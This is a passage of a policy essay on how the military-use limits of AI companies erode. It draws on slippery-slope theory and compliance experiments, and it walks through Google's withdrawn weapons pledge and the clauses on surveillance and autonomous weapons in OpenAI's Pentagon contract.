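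A step may also change who has power. Suppose half of a city's residents own guns, and 80 per cent of owners and 25 per cent of non-owners oppose a handgun ban. Overall, 52.5 per cent of residents then oppose it. If burdensome licensing reduces gun owners to 40 per cent of residents, opposition falls to 47 per cent and the ban can pass, though neither group has changed its views.

Momentum depends on perceived power. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said the National Rifle Association had lost its "aura of invincibility". Legislators can't measure a lobby's strength directly, so they estimate it from the lobby's recent record. A customer can learn about a supplier in the same way. If threatening to end a contract wins a trivial change of wording, the customer learns that threats work, which may be more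 useful to it than the new wording.

Volokh presents all of this as possibilities. He used hypothetical examples instead of case studies because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or the second would have happened anyway.

### Vague words and the appeal of "none"

Rizzo and Whitman trace many slippery slopes to language. As an illustration, each case can be placed on a scale from 0, the clearest case for refusing something, to 1, the clearest case for allowing it. The decision-makers follow precedent and treat two cases as similar if they lie less than 0.1 apart. They allow a case at 0.95, then one at 0.90 because it is similar to the last, then one at 0.85. Seventeen steps after the first decision, they allow a case at 0.10, which is nearly the clearest case for refusal. Each comparison was reasonable, but the decision-makers wrongly assumed that if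 the first case resembles the second and the second resembles the third, the first must resemble the third.

The word "mass" in a ban on mass surveillance is vague enough for this to happen. Suppose a lab agrees that searching the records of 100 people is not mass surveillance, and the customer then asks for 10 per cent more people each time. After 97 increases, the search covers more than a million people. But if the lab's early decisions had all been to refuse very large searches, the same reasoning would have led it to refuse smaller and smaller ones.

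A fixed numerical limit prevents gradual erosion only as long as people accept the number. Rizzo and Whitman point out that anyone who loses an argument about whether a case crosses a line can start another about where the line should be. If a lab's limit is 1,000 people, the customer will object, correctly, that nothing is wrong with 1,001.

A complete ban is easier to defend than a partial limit, for a reason the economist Thomas Schelling gave in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not agree on a place beforehand. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth's only special merit was that each person could expect the other to think of it. Such a solution is called a focal point. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applied the idea to poison gas. Enemies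 who cannot negotiate might imagine many partial limits, such as gas only against soldiers or only in defence, but each would have to guess which one the other had in mind. With "no gas", neither side has to guess, and both can recognise the first breach.

Other stopping points can have the same quality. The law professor Rick Hills calls such a point a "conceptual ledge", a natural place for the mind to rest, in a reply to slippery slope arguments that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments*. A national border or the need for a court order might be one. But a ban creates a focal point only if what it forbids is clear, and "mass surveillance" is not. A rule of "no records about people in the United States" comes much closer to a real zero, but it also excludes a great deal of harmless work.

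### What the experiments found

The classic experiment on small steps is Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser's *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). The researchers telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked these women, and others they had not called before, whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to classify everything in the house. Of the 36 women who had answered the earlier questions, 53 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of the 36 who had not been called before.

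In a second experiment, with 112 people, the large request was to put a big sign reading "Drive Carefully" on the front lawn. Only 17 per cent agreed when there had been no earlier request, but 76 per cent did if they had accepted a small safe-driving sign two weeks before. Even among people who had first signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, 47 per cent agreed. This suggests that the first step need not resemble the second, and may work by changing how people see themselves.

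Later research found that the technique works, but that its effects are much smaller than those reported in 1966. Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled the experiments of the following fifteen years and found a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the reverse. James Dillard and colleagues (1984) put the correlation at about 0.15 even under favourable conditions. If about half of all people comply overall, that means roughly 57 per cent comply with the technique and 43 per cent without it.

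Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman's *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009) came closest to testing the position of a lab watching its customer. In four laboratory studies, participants approved or rejected other people's estimates, such as the amount of money in a jar. They were more likely to approve inflated estimates when the inflation grew gradually than when it came all at once. However, journals have retracted four other papers that Gino co-wrote, a Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data. Because the 2009 finding depends on trust in its data, it should not count as evidence here.

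In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and colleagues, who did not include Gino, studied people's own conduct. Participants solved puzzles over three rounds and reported their own scores, so they could cheat for money. For one group, the reward per puzzle rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. About 60 per cent of this group cheated in the last round, compared with about 30 per cent of people who could cheat for $2.50 without smaller temptations first, according to a *Harvard Business Review* article by two of the researchers and Gino. Based on four studies, all by this one team, the researchers attribute the difference to moral disengagement, in which people find excuses for a small wrong and then reuse them for a larger one.

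Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the opposite for bribery. In the four experiments of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when the opportunity came all at once than when minor acts led up to it. One possible reason is that a single serious act is easier to excuse than a series of them. Both sets of results may be right, since the tasks differed, but they rule out any general law that people go wrong only gradually.

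Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford's *The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument* (2011) reports experiments relevant to how interpretations change. Putting a borderline item into a category made people more willing to admit another, and the effect was stronger the more alike the two items were. This is the process that Rizzo and Whitman describe, and it occurred in people with nothing to gain from stretching the word, whereas a customer who wants the data has a motive to stretch it.

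Without Gino and Bazerman, there is still some evidence that people slide in their own conduct and in how they use categories, but the claim that a watchdog will overlook someone else's gradual drift loses its main experimental support. The remaining evidence comes from individuals making small decisions over minutes or weeks. But a company has lawyers, records and people whose job is to object, and these may either slow a slide or give it official approval.

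### Pressures on a supplier

A company that sells to a large customer also faces pressures that affect it even if it is clear-headed and resolute. The economist Oliver Williamson described one in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Before two firms sign a contract, each can usually deal with someone else. Afterwards they invest in the relationship, and much of that investment would be worth little elsewhere. Since no contract covers everything, either side can later threaten to leave unless it gets better terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

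Suppose a lab expects 100 million dollars from a military contract. It must spend 60 million on secure facilities and specially trained staff and 20 million on running the service, leaving a profit of 20 million. Before signing, it would reject any extra term that it thought would cost more than 20 million. Once it has spent the 60 million, staying would bring in 80 million after running costs, while leaving would bring in perhaps 10 million from selling the equipment, so it would accept a term costing up to 70 million. If weakening a red line would cost the lab 50 million in reputation and lost staff, it would therefore agree to a change that it would have refused before signing.

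The military can also come to depend on the supplier. If it has built its planning around one model, it faces months of disruption if the supplier leaves, which gives the supplier leverage. The military can reduce this dependence by buying from several companies, but a supplier cannot easily replace the Pentagon as a customer.

Competition also weakens the reason for refusing. If a lab's aim is to prevent a use, its refusal works only if every capable rival also refuses. If each of seven rivals independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. An executive can then argue that refusing only changes which company gets paid. But the calculation assumes independence, and companies watch one another, so one visible refusal may make the next easier. A lab may also care about what it does itself, whether or not others would do it.

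Finally, the people who would defend the limit may resign in protest, which may embarrass the company but also leaves fewer employees to oppose the next step. If Volokh's figures for gun owners applied to a lab with 1,000 employees, half would care strongly about military use. Of that half, 80 per cent would oppose weakening a red line, as would 25 per cent of the rest, so total opposition would be 52.5 per cent. If 167 of the concerned half then resigned over a first contract and the company didn't replace them, opposition among the remaining employees would fall to 47 per cent. Opposition can also fall without any resignations, because people who dislike military work will stop applying.

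### What a flat ban stops, and how it breaks

A ban with clear terms defends well against the mechanisms that need a series of small, plausible steps. It leaves few borderline cases that precedent could be stretched to cover, and even a small breach is recognisable as one. It takes little work to administer compared with reviewing every request. It also gives negotiators no minor concession to offer, so the customer has less chance to learn that pressure works.

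It does much less against mechanisms that change what the company wants. The permitted work still pays for facilities that would make the forbidden work cheap. The lab still grows dependent on the contract, its staff still changes and its rivals still bid. These pressures make the company more willing to repeal the ban, even if nobody misreads it.

A ban is therefore more likely than a standard to fail all at once. A lab that reviews cases can give way on one request and keep the rest of its policy, whereas a lab with an absolute rule has to lose the customer or break the rule. Rizzo and Whitman suggest that allowing a few exceptions under a heavy burden of proof can protect a limit. American courts treat restrictions on the content of speech this way, striking down most of them but permitting those that serve an especially compelling interest. Rizzo and Whitman think this approach probably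 draws fewer attacks on the rule itself than an absolute ban would, because people with the strongest cases can seek an exception instead. They add that it fails if later decision-makers treat each exception as a precedent.

Clear rules also encourage evasion, which can lead to stricter rules step by step. Volokh wrote an article supporting cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights, and readers pointed out that drivers could hide behind floppy hats and large sunglasses. The obvious remedy would be to fine the car's owner no matter who was driving, which many people might have rejected as unfair at the outset. Volokh sees nothing wrong with that remedy, but acknowledges that his article could have warned readers who do. A lab that catches its customer splitting one large search into many small ones may respond by blocking small searches too. The wider ban will stop more legitimate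 work, and the customer will have a better case for abolishing it.

Unlike gradual reinterpretation, an abrupt repeal is visible in a public usage policy, so employees, legislators and other customers can respond to it. Even the clearest ban does not prevent lapses in enforcement.

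## Google: a weapons pledge made in 2018 and withdrawn in 2025

In June 2018, after employees protested a drone contract, Google published limits on its weapons and surveillance work. It publicly withdrew them in February 2025, removing them from its website. The wording had stayed in place for more than six years while Google's business with governments grew, so the dates offer some evidence on whether a written ban weakens gradually or is dropped all at once.

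### The drone contract

In September 2017, Google signed an 18-month contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The military had 1,100 drones and more images than its analysts could handle, and it wanted to better target its strikes on the Islamic State. Google held the contract through ECS Federal, a Virginia company, and The Intercept (2018) describes this arrangement as an attempt to conceal the contract. Executives played down the work as a $9 million deal, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

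After Gizmodo and The Intercept exposed the contract in March 2018, employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it. They also wanted Google to publish and enforce a clear policy against ever building "warfare technology", according to Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. The petition drew more than 4,000 signatures and at least a dozen employees resigned, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune, *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Firstpost gives the figures as 4,600 and 13. Fortune (2021) later noted that 4,000 people were only about 4 per cent of the workforce. Executives replied that the tools were for non-offensive tasks and would help save lives.

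On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew its Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Google had no published rule against the work then. Pressure from employees ended Google's work on Maven, and they could organise because journalists had found out about the project. Greene did not rule out other military AI contracts, and her division was still pursuing a much larger Pentagon deal.

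### Four applications Google would not pursue

Six days later, Google published its AI Principles, which set out seven general aims, such as being "socially beneficial", and four areas in which the company would "not design or deploy" AI. One was weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help injure them. Another was "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

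The weapons item works as a rule in clear cases, such as software that steers a missile, because nobody has to deliberate over them. It works as a standard when a product has several uses, because somebody has to decide which purpose is the principal one and how directly it leads to injury. Maven was a hard case of this kind, since Google's software labelled objects in video and other people decided what to do about them. A Google representative told The Verge, in a report that TechYes reproduces, that the new text arguably permitted Maven but that the project was too close for comfort. Google therefore read its ban more strictly at first than the words required.

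The surveillance item is entirely a standard. Fortune (2018) pointed out that Google had not specified the norms, and that the United States was then rewriting many of them. Because the limit depends on norms, it changes when they do. If enough governments adopt a practice, it may become accepted, and the ban will then cover less even if Google keeps the same wording.

Google alone decided what the list meant, no customer had promised to respect it, and no outsider could demand a ruling. In a post for Google on the same day, Greene went further than the list by ruling out AI "for weaponized systems", but admitted that the company could not control every downstream use of its technology. Google also did not promise to keep the list permanently, and the 2024 edition of its *AI Principles* included a warning that "this list may evolve".

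Google never gave up the military as a customer. In the 2018 text, it said it would actively look for work in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The petitioners had asked for a flat ban on warfare technology, but they got a narrower one that left considerable room for judgement.

### Same words, more contracts

The first big test came in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Bids were due four days later, according to Detrick (2018). Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes Google's two reasons in full: it "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and parts of the contract lay outside its government certifications. The missing certifications might have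 kept Google out anyway, which weakens JEDI as evidence that the principles drove the decision. Still, Google treated doubt as a reason to refuse, which is about the strictest way to apply a vague limit.

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities. In the statement Breese quotes, Google said the work was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence, but did not invoke its principles.

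That answer suits a ban on products whose principal purpose is injury. A cloud for a whole government has no such purpose, even if one ministry uses it for something violent. The terms on service are the bigger problem, because Google signed away its right to cut off an Israeli agency even if it concluded that the agency was using its cloud for surveillance that broke the principles.

By November 2021, Google also wanted part of JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). At a staff meeting, Pichai read out a question, which had received almost 1,000 employee votes, about what had changed since Google stayed out of JEDI because of its principles. Thomas Kurian, who now ran the cloud business, replied that Google could help in many areas "with no conflict to Google's AI principles", according to *Google's Pursuit of Military Cloud Deal Was Among Top Issues*, a CNBC report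 published by NBC DFW.

Kurian fairly pointed out that Google could choose its tasks under the new contract, JWCC, because several vendors would share it. But the Pentagon had not yet sent out its request for proposals, and Kurian said he did not know all the details. That kind of uncertainty had been a reason to stay out in 2018, but by 2021 Google was prepared to join first and deal with conflicts as they came up.

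Kurian also wrote that the work would follow "the processes we've developed around our AI Principles", as GovConWire reported. His examples of possible Pentagon uses of the cloud included storing personnel and medical records and analysing recruitment, none of which is close to the applications the principles forbade. Google won a share of the $9 billion contract in December 2022, according to Daily AI Bites. The list of forbidden applications had not changed, but Google had greatly changed how it interpreted the list, reversing its approach to doubtful cases.

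### The list comes down

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its principles with three broad commitments, to "bold innovation", responsible development and "collaborative progress". Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, announced them in a Google post, *Responsible AI*. The post explained why the company was updating its principles but did not mention that the new edition of Google's *AI Principles* no longer included the list of forbidden applications.

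| Google would not pursue (2018) | Form | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Standard | The weighing test remains and covers all work |
| Weapons, and technologies whose principal purpose is injury | Rule in clear cases, otherwise a standard | Gone |
| Surveillance that violates accepted norms | Standard | Gone |
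| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Standard | Remains as a general aim |

Google dropped two items altogether, the ones about weapons and surveillance. That left case-by-case review, in which Google asks whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh" the risks.

Hassabis and Manyika argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI, which they believed democracies should win. They wanted companies that share democratic values to work with governments to support national security.

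The point about general-purpose technology is a good one. In 2018, Google could ask what a system was for before building it. A model such as Gemini, which writes emails and summarises documents, has no principal purpose in that sense, so the old weapons item would rarely have applied to it. This is a reason to rewrite the ban as a limit on how customers use the model, but it doesn't explain why Google needed no limit on weapons at all, and according to the same post, the company's ordinary terms of use still prohibited some things. Similarly, the argument about democracies supports selling to the American military but doesn't settle which uses the seller should accept.

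### What Google agreed to with the Pentagon

In July 2025, five months after the revision, Google accepted one of the Pentagon's prototype agreements. It agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead several seminars on "responsible AI", according to contract documents The Intercept obtained.

Gemini also became available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. By February 2026, press reports indicated that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for "all lawful purposes" in unclassified work and had removed some of the model's restrictions. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, recalls sharing those reports with colleagues at the time (Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*). On April 27, the Pentagon said it was adding two newer Gemini models to the portal (Salcedo (2026), *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal,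 US Says*).

That same day, Google amended its existing contract to let the Pentagon run Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reports. The military uses those networks for work including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, confirmed the deal to CNBC (CDO Magazine, 2026), but the full terms are classified and the public knows them only from leaks.

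The agreement mentions both contested uses, stating that Google's technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), legal experts see no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon in this wording. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance and that Google's gave none. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine that guarantee.

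Even if "should not" were binding, the Pentagon would mostly decide what oversight is "appropriate". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites a source who says Google has no veto over particular uses. On Bullock's reading, Google also has to remove any safeguard in the model that stops the government from doing something lawful. It would do so at the government's request, without necessarily learning what the government wanted to do.

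Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google could also cite the consequences of refusing, since the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk two months earlier. Turner accepts that the pressure was real but thinks Google could have made a counteroffer, or lobbied Congress for legal safeguards even if it had to sign.

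Case-by-case review has also had some effect. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting that Tom's Hardware cites. Turner gives the company credit for this but objects that reviewers can weigh only what they can see. The purpose of a drone swarm is plain from the project description, but under the classified agreement the Pentagon need not tell Google what it uses Gemini for.

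Hassabis told staff that Google's principles had not changed, because the company still asks whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. Turner answers that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. Hassabis is right that the weighing test dates from 2018, but Google's principles at that time also ruled out weapons regardless of the test. In 2025 Google removed that exclusion, which left weapons subject to the weighing test.

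### Why the staff lost the second time

Employees began to organise in late February 2026, two months before the deal, when about 250 signed a petition that Turner addressed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and he then signed a court brief backing Anthropic. Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. These included a review body whose advice executives could override only if a yearly report to AI staff disclosed the override. Turner says that Hassabis referred the draft to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment, and that other senior managers kept assuring him Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

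Hours before news of the agreement broke, more than 560 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse it, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. They argued that the only way Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses was to "reject any classified workloads", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. This rule is much stricter than the one Google adopted in 2018, and Google could apply it without seeing any prompts.

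The letter drew about 1,000 signatures, roughly a quarter of the Maven total, and management did not change its position. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees across the industry. She said Google had learned from 2018 and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because the company never clearly told them.

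Several opponents left Google. Turner resigned, as did a Google director in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*) and the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Dean left in August. Fortune (2026) reported a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" at DeepMind around that time, but Turner notes that no public information ties Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. Whatever their reasons for leaving, Google now has fewer senior people who might object to the next amendment.

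### Erosion or a change of policy?

If military business had weakened the pledge, that business should have grown before Google changed the text, and the record only partly fits that order. Google adopted a looser reading of the pledge between JEDI and JWCC, and by the end of 2022 it had a large Pentagon contract to protect. But the biggest steps came after the repeal, with the prototype agreement five months later and the classified agreement almost fifteen months later. Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction came eleven months after Google withdrew the pledge, so it cannot have caused the withdrawal.

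A deliberate change of policy explains the repeal better. Google made the change in one day and cited technology and geopolitics rather than any particular contract. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use a year earlier, and *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* describes the revision as Google following the rest of the industry. President Trump had taken office fifteen days before the repeal, though the timing alone doesn't show that politics drove the decision.

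New leadership explains at most part of Google's reversal, because the people at the top largely stayed and changed their position. Google's founders gave up their executive posts in 2019 and Kurian succeeded Greene, which may account for the more relaxed reading in 2021. But Pichai introduced the list in 2018 and was still chief executive when Google withdrew it. Hassabis had signed the same pledge against autonomous weapons as Dean, and he co-wrote the post that announced the new principles.

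Erosion of the list probably made that decision easier. Once Google decided it could join a Pentagon-wide cloud contract under the old text, the list was costing it little business, but opponents also had little to defend. Google gave up three pieces of Pentagon work over these years, but only JEDI while the list was in force. It decided against renewing Maven under pressure from staff, before the list existed, and its reviewers turned down the drone swarm a year after Google dropped the list.

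The Maven decision also worried some Pentagon officials during the 2026 negotiations. In March, the New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner reproduces, that they were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 and might do so again. A customer with that worry has good reason to insist on terms that give the supplier no veto, and Google agreed to such terms six weeks later.

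## OpenAI: from a ban on military use to limits defined by existing law

OpenAI dropped its ban on military work in January 2024, a year before Google withdrew its weapons pledge. Until then, its usage policy had prohibited weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. The ban covered an Army payroll tool as well as targeting software, so OpenAI could usually apply it without judging whether a project would cause harm.

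According to TechRadar, several OpenAI employees have revealed that the Pentagon had access to the company's models while the ban on military use was in force. The Pentagon got that access through a contract with Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology. OpenAI's policy was of little use when a partner could supply the same models.

### A shorter policy and a first arms partner

The new policy still told users not to harm people or to develop or use weapons. When The Intercept asked about the missing words, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. OpenAI later added that some national security work fitted its mission, citing a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. It was unclear whether the old wording allowed such work. That ambiguity is a fair objection to a broad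 ban, but a one-line exception for defensive cybersecurity would have resolved it.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. OpenAI's policy still prohibited using its services to develop weapons or destroy property, and helping to shoot down a drone comes close to both. OpenAI said the work was defensive, would protect American and allied personnel, and did not involve systems designed to harm others. Eleven months after changing the policy's text, OpenAI was already interpreting the remaining prohibitions rather narrowly.

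OpenAI's prototype agreement with the Pentagon followed in June 2025. *OpenAI Signs $200M Defense Department Deal* (Crouse, 2025) reported that OpenAI had grouped its public-sector products under a new name, OpenAI for Government. The company said all government use had to comply with its usage guidelines, though Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* found it unclear how far these applied to defence work. In February 2026, OpenAI brought a custom ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes as serving 3 million civilian and military staff.

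By then, the Pentagon had committed only about 2 million dollars under the 2025 agreement, according to Poulson in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. OpenAI could have ended the agreement with little financial loss, so if money weakened its limits, it was mostly money the company hoped to earn later.

### When the weapons clause applies

On February 27, 2026, hours after Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. It published extracts from the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines without exceptions: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract, however, first lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes"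 and then defines each limit by reference to existing law and policy.

The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause does not itself require human control, so if no law, regulation, or Department policy requires it for a particular weapon, the clause does not apply and the opening grant covers the use.

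The main authority is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, last rewritten in January 2023. It lets the military build autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. The weapons' design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. A commander who chooses where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon has exercised some judgment, even if nobody looks at the target before the weapon hits it.

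Most of the directive's firm requirements concern procedure. The military must test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

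With those requirements in hand, one can work out roughly what OpenAI's clause forbids:

| Use of the model | What existing policy requires | Does the clause forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing targets that an officer approves one by one | Appropriate human judgement | No, because the model does not direct the weapon independently |
| Directing a weapon that picks its own targets, after senior officials have approved it | Review, testing and appropriate human judgement | Probably not, because the policy permits such weapons |
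| Directing the same weapon without the review | Review, though not human control as such | Doubtful, though it may breach the promise to follow oversight protocols |
| Continuing an attack outside the commander's chosen area | Stop, or ask an operator | Yes |
| Deciding to launch a nuclear weapon | A human decision, under the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Yes |

The second row describes what people usually mean by fully autonomous weapons, and in that case the announced red line and the contract differ. The Pentagon could argue that it had met every condition in the directive and that human control was therefore not required. OpenAI could answer that "appropriate" judgement must sometimes mean control, but it would be disputing the meaning of a Pentagon policy with the officials who wrote it.

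The ban on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same authorities.

### Data that the government buys

The original surveillance clause required intelligence work on "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and with a list of statutes, orders and directives. It then stated that the system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", and added "as consistent with these authorities".

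Suppose a Pentagon agency pays a data broker for a year of location records, collected by apps on two million phones in an American city. An analyst asks the model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships. Most people would call this mass surveillance, but the clause probably would not have stopped it.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of a customer's movements. The government's view is that this does not apply to records it buys on the open market. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* recounts that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, confirmed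 in 2024 that it bought browsing data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) mainly governs interception and compelled disclosure, and the Pentagon's intelligence manual treats information that anyone can buy as publicly available.

The agency in the example could therefore say that the records were not "private information", or that its monitoring was not "unconstrained". The DIA told Senator Ron Wyden's office that its staff needed special permission to search the American part of its location data, and had received it five times in two and a half years. That requirement is a real safeguard, but it would also put the searches outside the clause, because they would not be "unconstrained". The agency could also say that the purchase was consistent with the listed authorities, because its lawyers had already concluded that it was.

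OpenAI's staff struggled to answer this. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, first said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do such things, but the DIA's statement contradicts that. She later conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying commercial data, but said the contract made a ban on mass domestic surveillance a binding condition. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, said both sides shared this interpretation. Neither pointed Transformer to a clause that supported it. A shared interpretation offers some protection while the people who share it are in office, but nothing in the published text would have bound their successors to it.

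### The backlash and the March amendment

Tillipman writes that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and that a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. The employees' companies did not follow them. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, told Fortune that the companies could have "closed ranks" against the Pentagon on behalf of the public.

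OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions on X and then asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had handled the talks, to rework the contract. On March 2, Altman wrote to employees, "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," and said the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on new language but had not formally signed it.

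The first new sentence provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon says it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement.

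Tillipman objects to the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", because it might either reinforce the ban or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. She favours the second reading because the rest of the agreement also defines its limits by law and leaves interpretation to the government.

The second sentence is a good reason to doubt that reading. The Pentagon has long considered it lawful to buy data about Americans, so if the amendment prohibited only unlawful surveillance, the words about commercially acquired information would prohibit almost nothing. Lawyers generally avoid readings that leave a clause without effect. The agency with two million phone records would now have a much harder case to make. On this point the amendment goes beyond what the law requires, despite its opening phrase.

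The word "intentionally" is more troublesome. The analyst might be looking for one foreign agent and ask the model which phones were near the agent's phone each day, and the model might return the movements of 3,000 Americans. Because the analyst was tracking a foreigner, the Pentagon could call the data on Americans incidental, even though that result was predictable. Intelligence agencies have made this distinction for decades. Under FISA, they may target foreigners abroad and keep many of the messages that Americans exchanged with them. Tillipman's remedy would be to define surveillance to include such foreseeable results, or to set a procedure for handling them.

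The phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" also excludes some people living in the United States. In surveillance law, a US person is roughly a citizen or permanent resident, so the published amendment does not protect a foreign student in Ohio or an undocumented immigrant, even from deliberate tracking.

Despite these gaps, the limit became stricter three days after OpenAI signed, whereas on a slippery slope we would expect it to loosen. OpenAI had published the clauses, so critics could point to the exact words that were missing and press for the change. An official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", which suggests that the Pentagon did not think it had given up much.

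### Cloud, classifiers, staff and frozen law

OpenAI has always relied on more than the wording of its limits. It argues that its cloud-only deployment, its "safety stack" of trained refusals and classifiers, and its security-cleared staff make those limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's were.

Keeping the model in the cloud helps enforce the ban on autonomous weapons more than OpenAI's other limits. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, known as edge deployment, and that its contract does not allow this. That reasoning holds for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a drone with a working link can receive its targets from a data centre. The restriction therefore rules out some autonomous weapons, while the contract and the classifiers must prevent the others. It does not limit surveillance, because searching millions of records is typical data-centre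 work.

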